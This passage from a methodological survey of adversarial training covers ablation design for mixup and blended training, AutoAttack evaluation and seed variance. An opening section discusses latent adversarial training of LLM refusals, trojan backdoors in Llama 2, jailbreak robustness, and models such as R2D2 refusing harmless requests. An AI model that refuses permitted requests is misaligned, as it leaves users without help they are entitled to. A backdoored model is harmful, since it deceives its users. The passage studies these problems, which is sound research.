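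Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, got a different result from the same control. Their method perturbs only the embeddings, and the same fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness. This may be because they trained their models to refuse with one fixed sentence, while Sheshadri and colleagues used varied refusals written by another model. How much the perturbations contribute seems to depend on how good the ordinary refusal training is.

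*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares three versions of Llama 2: the standard chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with perturbations in the fourth layer. This comparison can show whether it matters where the perturbation is applied, but it can't separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the additional fine-tuning, because the standard model had neither.

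### Random perturbations in hidden layers

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) included a control that added random noise to hidden layers, with the noise the same size as the adversarial perturbations. They trained each method with several perturbation sizes, tested many checkpoints, and compared the resulting trade-off curves instead of single models.

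On ImageNet, latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs throughout. On text, its advantage was smaller and less consistent. When the task was to detect descriptions of people being injured, latent perturbations did better than random or embedding perturbations at the most balanced trade-offs, but not everywhere on the trade-off curve. Over the whole curve, they improved performance on adversarial texts by only about 1% more than embedding perturbations did.

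Casper and colleagues also tested whether further training removes a trojan, a hidden trigger planted in the training data that makes the model produce a chosen output. They planted the same trojans in Llama 2, then trained it further on two datasets. Latent perturbations removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did on one dataset, and worse on the other. In some settings, latent, embedding and random perturbations all strengthened a trojan. They did not test jailbreaks, so their random-perturbation control doesn't show whether Sheshadri and colleagues' gains require an adversarial direction.

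### Harmless requests as the clean data

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so measuring robustness is of little use without also measuring how often the model refuses harmless prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the developers of R2D2, an earlier method that trains on word-level attacks, needed harmless data to stop the model from refusing every prompt.

The comparison with blended image training is loose because a clean image and its adversarial version have the same label, while harmless and harmful requests should get opposite responses. Removing the harmless data therefore removes the only examples that teach the model when not to refuse.

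Training can also prevent this without harmless data. Xhonneux and colleagues tested one method with harmless conversations and another, CAPO, which instead has a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. They report that both improved robustness while keeping the models useful. However, the two methods use different losses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless data. Sheshadri and colleagues' two runs don't isolate it either, because both used harmless data.

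The format of requests can also hide needless refusals. Chat models normally receive each request in a standard format that marks it as a user's message. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations used this format when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. When the format was used for both, R2D2 often refused harmless requests. The earlier evaluations had in effect measured safety and usefulness on two different systems, as happens when an image classifier uses one set of normalisation layers for clean accuracy and another for robust accuracy.

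To detect models that refuse too widely, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as a request for a story, in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. The matching style is important because a model may learn to refuse any short command instead of recognising harm. Models trained with the paper's own methods refused far fewer of these requests than the model trained with R2D2. The test can expose a model that refuses widely, but it can't measure small differences between methods, because each refusal changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

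## How to design a comparison that separates the effects

Ten training runs can separate the effects of adversarial examples, clean images, mixup and soft labels. They need matching settings, several random seeds and a test with AutoAttack. With a ten-step attack, one set of ten runs takes about as much computation as 77 ordinary training runs. A smaller set of five is enough to answer the main question and takes about as much computation as 48 ordinary runs.

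### The ten training runs

Suppose a paper promotes Interpolated Adversarial Training, which trains on both clean and adversarial images and applies mixup to each half. The other runs each help test a different explanation for the method's results.

| Run | What the model trains on | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary images | The attack is too weak to fool even an undefended model |
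| Clean with mixup | Mixed ordinary images | Mixup alone produces the robustness |
| Pure adversarial | Adversarial examples only | Adversarial examples alone do as well as the full recipe |
| Blended | Clean and adversarial images | Blending without mixup does as well |
| Clean half mixed | The same blend, with mixup on the clean images | Mixing the adversarial examples is unnecessary |
| Adversarial half mixed | The same blend, with mixup on the adversarial examples | Mixing the clean images is unnecessary |
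| Both halves mixed | The full recipe | – |
| Smoothed labels | The blend without mixup, with labels as soft as mixup's | Soft labels do as well as mixup |
| Random noise | Clean images and randomly perturbed ones | Any perturbation of this size would do |
| Clean copies | Two ordinary versions of each image | Extra images in each update explain the gain |

The blended run and its three mixup versions form a four-cell comparison, including two runs that Lamb and colleagues did not include in their original experiments. The blended run also needs to be repeated with at least one other value of w, so that the recipe can be compared with a trade-off curve rather than a single point.

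The clean-copies run controls for the number of images in each update, which blending can double. A model trained on 128 photographs and their adversarial versions learns from 256 images at a time. The clean-copies run also uses 256, but the second 128 are new crops and flips of the same photographs. These extra clean images can explain a gain in clean accuracy over ordinary training, but not a gain in robustness.

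### Matching the labels and the noise

The smoothing run has to soften labels as much as mixup does. With α = 1, the larger of λ and 1 − λ averages 0.75. With ten equally common classes, the two images share a class one time in ten, and that class then keeps its full weight. The largest label weight therefore averages

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775

Label smoothing with weight s gives the true class 1 − s + s/10, or 1 − 0.9s. When s = 0.25, the true class gets 0.775 and each of the other nine gets 0.025. Here s is the average share of the smaller image in a mixture, so 0.25 doesn't depend on the number of classes if they are equally common. With α = 0.2, that share is about 0.10.

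Mixup gives the remaining label weight to one class, while smoothing spreads it over all classes, but this difference matters less than it seems. If a developer mixes the labels of each pair but trains on the dominant image unmixed, the average loss over many random pairs is the same as with smoothing at s = 0.25, because the loss is linear in the label.

Pang and colleagues tested smoothing weights on either side of this value in pure adversarial training. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 both raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points on an 18-layer network, and by 0.8 and 0.5 points respectively on a wide network. Clean accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 points. Soft labels could therefore explain a robustness gain of less than a point from mixup, but probably not a gain of several points in clean accuracy.

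The random-noise run needs perturbations as large as the adversarial ones, so it should move every value by the full 8 levels, up or down at random. This requires no attack. For an almost exact match in size, a developer can run PGD and then randomly flip the sign of each change, which preserves its size but not its direction. The PGD version takes as much computation as the blended run.

### Matching the computation

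Blending with a K-step attack takes K + 2 forward-backward passes through the network per image, the same as AdvProp. Pure adversarial training takes K + 1 because it leaves out the clean original. Ordinary training takes one, with or without mixup. The clean-copies run takes two, as does the run with random noise made without an attack.

With K = 10 attack steps, blending takes 12 passes and pure adversarial training takes 11, a difference of 9%. Training the pure adversarial model for 109 epochs instead of 100 would make up for this. With a one-step attack, blending takes three passes and pure adversarial training takes two, so blending takes 50% more computation.

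These counts assume that blended training attacks every image. Some recipes instead split a batch of 128 into 64 clean images and 64 adversarial ones. Each update then takes 64 × 11 + 64 = 768 passes, compared with 1,408 for pure adversarial training, and uses half as many adversarial examples. A paper should say which version it used.

Batch size can also affect robustness directly. On a wide network, Pang and colleagues found that doubling the batch from 128 to 256 lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 52.90%. Doubling the learning rate as well brought it back up to 56.09%. They kept the number of epochs fixed, so the larger batch also meant fewer updates. Comparisons of blending should therefore match the number of updates and try more than one learning rate.

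### Settings that have to stay the same

All ten runs need the same architecture, number of updates, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and ordinary augmentation. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, most of the difference of more than seven points that weight decay made under PGD remained under AutoAttack, and other neglected settings mattered too:

| Change, with other settings fixed | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
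|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | Wide | +0.20 | +5.76 |
| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | Wide | −0.07 | +3.47 |
| Optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam | 18-layer | +0.68 | −4.47 |
| Batch normalisation from training to evaluation mode during the attack | Wide | +1.31 | −0.26 |

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, which raised one wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.54% to 53.80%. With better settings, their TRADES models beat the leading published results of the time, including those of newer methods.

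The batch-normalisation mode used during the attack is easy to overlook. In training mode, every PGD step updates the running averages that the network will use at test time, so half-finished adversarial examples affect them. Evaluation mode leaves the averages unchanged. Using it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. If only the new method used evaluation mode, this gain could look like an effect of mixup.

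Using one weight decay for every run isn't always fair, because mixup may work best with a different value from the baseline. A good solution is to try the same short list of values for each run, choose the best one on validation images, and report results at both the shared and the chosen value. If a new method gets twenty trials and its baseline gets one, the extra tuning gives the new method an advantage unrelated to mixup.

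The rule for choosing a checkpoint also has to match. Gowal and colleagues used the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images, separate from the training and test sets. That is enough images to avoid a badly overfitted checkpoint, but too few to reliably distinguish checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy.

The labels "clean-trained" and "adversarially-trained" can leave out these details. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used both labels in a comparison of clothing-image classifiers. The adversarially trained models used a blended loss with w = 0.5, and early stopping selected checkpoints by clean validation accuracy, which can keep rising while robustness falls. Training stopped after five epochs without improvement for the clean models and after seven for the adversarially trained ones. These choices may not matter for Durgule's question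 of whether the path of a PGD attack reveals how robust a model is, but they mean the comparison can't measure the effect of adversarial examples alone.

### When AutoAttack is enough

Mixup and blending change how a model trains, but leave an ordinary network at test time. AutoAttack is usually a reliable test for such a network. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from their leaderboard because standard attacks can fail on them:

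- models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere;
- models that make random choices while classifying an image;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each image.

These models need an adaptive attack, which is one designed for the particular defence. So does any model whose robust accuracy falls by more than 0.2 points when Square Attack is run after the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack prints a warning when this happens.

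A model that triggers no warning isn't necessarily robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, a defence that adds random noise to its inputs had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 11.3% under an adaptive attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen published defences, including Mixup Inference, although nearly all of the papers proposing them had tried adaptive attacks. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to find adversarial examples against the new defence. A paper that proposes a combined method therefore also needs a baseline that uses adversarial training alone.

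Another useful check is to test models on adversarial examples transferred from a different network. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses. On a small network, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. Yet adversarial examples made with an ordinary network still fooled the new models, because the training had disrupted their gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues also compared reward-based and ordinary training, each with and without adversarial examples, using the same adversarial procedure. That is the right design, but the comparison would still have been misleading if it had relied on PGD alone.

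Soft labels need similar care. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that one version of its method greatly reduced robustness under AutoAttack, and suggests that models with very low confidence are vulnerable to that attack. Reporting accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack exposes this problem. Gowal and colleagues found an extreme case with another training loss, where accuracy fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under stronger attacks.

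When an evaluator uses several attacks, an image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose two attacks each leave a model with 50% accuracy but cause errors on partly different images. If the model classifies only 42% of images correctly under both attacks, its robust accuracy is 42%.

Evaluators should also check the attack code. An early version of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected version saves the adversarial images, and a separate program tests them against the original defence.

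Testing at a single perturbation budget can also hide part of the result. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend plotting robust accuracy against the budget. When they ranked ten models on ImageNet, changing the budget moved every model by at least two places. This matters for mixup because Interpolated Adversarial Training did better than its baseline at 2/255 but worse at 5/255. The combination of attacks that Scionis, Melis and colleagues used estimated the accuracy curves at least as accurately as AutoAttack for 10 of 13 new models when the attack limited the change to each input value.

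### How much difference chance can make

For a model with accuracy p on n test images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about one point on either side. Some papers use fewer images to save time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which raises the standard error to 1.6 points.

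Two models tested on separate sets of 10,000 images would have a standard error of 0.71 points for the difference between them. But researchers normally test both on the same images, and a paired test makes use of this. Let b be the number of images that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only model B does. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

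If, on 10,000 test examples, only model A is right on 600 (b) and only model B is right on 500 (c), model A is one point more accurate, with a standard error of 0.33 points. That difference is three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two results were treated as independent, the same difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. McNemar's test is the standard version of this paired comparison.

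A paired test compares two trained models, not two training methods. Retraining with a different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the images, which produces a different model. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same network ten times with pure adversarial training, the standard deviation was 0.23 points for robust accuracy and 1.20 points for clean accuracy.

Other papers report different amounts of variation:

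- *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) gives 0.18 points for robust accuracy and 0.08 for clean accuracy, from five runs of its baseline.
- *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives 0.06 to 0.07 for robust accuracy, from three runs of each method.
- *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives 0.2 to 0.7, also from three runs, under attacks that change only a few pixels.

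A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough. If the estimate is 0.06, the true value could easily be 0.3. Researchers also can't assume that the standard deviation of one measure applies to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees robustness, and found a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds.

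The next table shows how large a difference must be to be distinguishable from seed noise, using the standard deviations from Gowal and colleagues. Each figure is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, in points.

| Seeds per run | Robust, two runs compared | Robust, interaction | Clean, two runs compared | Clean, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 2.72 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 1.75 | 2.28 |
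| 10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 1.54 |

An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two cells because it combines four noisy averages instead of two. With n seeds per cell and a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the standard error is σ√(2/n) for a difference and 2σ/√n for an interaction, so an interaction needs twice as many seeds per cell to reach the same standard error. Pang and colleagues found an overlap of about a quarter of a point between label smoothing and a smoother activation function, and measuring it would take about 14 seeds per cell.

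Extra computation is better used for new training runs than for repeating the attack. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points.

Researchers should report the average over seeds, not the best seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites an earlier finding that ordinary models which did better on one test set did almost no better on a second, so choosing the best seed mostly selects for luck. Publishing every run, as *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) does for its five, lets readers make their own comparisons. Ten runs allow 45 pairwise comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance, so researchers should choose the important ones in advance.

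### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A paper reports that Interpolated Adversarial Training raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.5% to 88.1%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD falls only from 52.0% to 50.6%. The paper uses pure adversarial training as its baseline and attributes the gain to mixup. Another team then trains all ten models with five seeds each and adds a blended model with w = 0.7.

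| Run | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean with mixup | 96.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Pure adversarial | 82.5% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Blended, w = 0.5 | 86.0% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| Blended, w = 0.7 | 88.4% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| Clean half mixed | 88.0% | 49.6% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial half mixed | 86.2% | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| Both halves mixed | 88.1% | 50.6% | 44.9% |
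| Smoothed labels | 86.1% | 50.7% | 46.6% |
| Random noise | 94.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Clean copies | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 points for clean accuracy and 0.25 points for accuracy under AutoAttack. The difference between two runs is therefore uncertain by about 0.9 points for clean accuracy and 0.4 points under AutoAttack.

Blending clean and adversarial examples without mixup raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points, which is 63% of the reported gain, but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points. Applying mixup to the clean half adds another 2.0 points of clean accuracy with no measurable change in robustness. Applying it to the adversarial half as well adds only 0.1 points of clean accuracy and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by another 1.2 points.

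Applying mixup to the adversarial half raises accuracy by 1.0 points over the blended run under PGD but lowers it by 1.2 under AutoAttack, so the PGD result is misleading. Smoothed labels produce a similar gain under PGD, so soft labels may be the cause. Smoothing barely changes clean accuracy, so it doesn't explain the benefit of mixing the clean images.

A larger w might have given the same clean accuracy without mixup. A straight line between the two blended models puts AutoAttack accuracy at 44.0% when clean accuracy is 88.0%. The model that applies mixup only to the clean half has 46.1%, 2.1 points above the line. The full recipe is about one point above the line.

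The interaction between the two uses of mixup is −0.1 ± 1.1 points for clean accuracy, so the data can't rule out an interaction of about a point.

Blending produced most of the gain in clean accuracy, and mixup on clean images produced most of the rest. Mixup on adversarial examples made the model less robust, so a developer should leave it out. Mixing adversarial examples also weakens their perturbations, which might by itself explain the loss of robustness. Training the blended model at 6/255 would test this.

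### From results to conclusions

These conclusions apply when the differences are larger than their uncertainty and the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack or a stronger test.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Clean training with mixup has almost no robust accuracy | Mixup alone doesn't explain the recipe's robustness |
| The blended run matches the full recipe | Mixup adds nothing to blending |
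| Another value of w matches the recipe on clean and robust accuracy | The recipe only moves along the existing trade-off |
| Mixing only the clean half matches the full recipe | Mixing the adversarial examples is unnecessary |
| The recipe gains only when both halves are mixed | The gain belongs to the combination |
| Smoothed labels match the recipe | Soft labels are enough to produce mixup's gain |
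| The recipe beats clean training on clean accuracy, but random noise does as well | The clean gain doesn't need an adversarial direction |
| The recipe beats clean training on clean accuracy, but clean copies do as well | Extra images in each update are enough to explain the clean gain |
| The recipe gains under PGD but not under AutoAttack | The recipe has not improved robustness |
| The recipe gains at the final checkpoint but not at the best one | Mixup reduces robust overfitting, and early stopping does as well |
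| The recipe beats every control and lies above the trade-off curve | The recipe offers a real improvement in this setting |

A difference smaller than its uncertainty doesn't show that two runs are equal. To conclude that mixup makes no useful difference, researchers should decide in advance the largest effect they would ignore, perhaps half a point, and train with enough seeds to rule out anything larger.

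### A smaller set of runs

With a limited budget, five runs are enough to test the main explanations:

1. clean with mixup;
2. pure adversarial;
3. blended;
4. blended with the clean half mixed;
5. blended with both halves mixed.

With ten attack steps, these runs take as much computation as 48 ordinary training runs, or 144 with three seeds. Three seeds can reveal a one-point change in robust accuracy if results vary between seeds about as much as Gowal and colleagues found, but they may miss a two-point change in clean accuracy.

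The next run to add is the blended model with another value of w, followed by a run with smoothed labels. Runs with random noise and clean copies matter mainly when a paper reports better clean accuracy than ordinary training. If a paper already compares its recipe with pure adversarial training and the budget allows only one more run, that run should be the blended baseline.

Shortening the training attack to save computation is risky, because in Xie and Yuille's experiments it hurt models trained on a blend of clean and adversarial examples far more than models trained only on adversarial ones. Testing fewer images is also a poor way to save computation, since using 1,000 instead of 10,000 makes the standard error about three times as large. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours to run AutoAttack on one wide CIFAR-10 model with a single graphics processor, though it runs much faster on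 models with little robustness.

Readers who can't train models can ask the developers of each published model for a list of the test images it classified correctly under attack. These lists are enough to run a paired test and take almost no extra work to provide.
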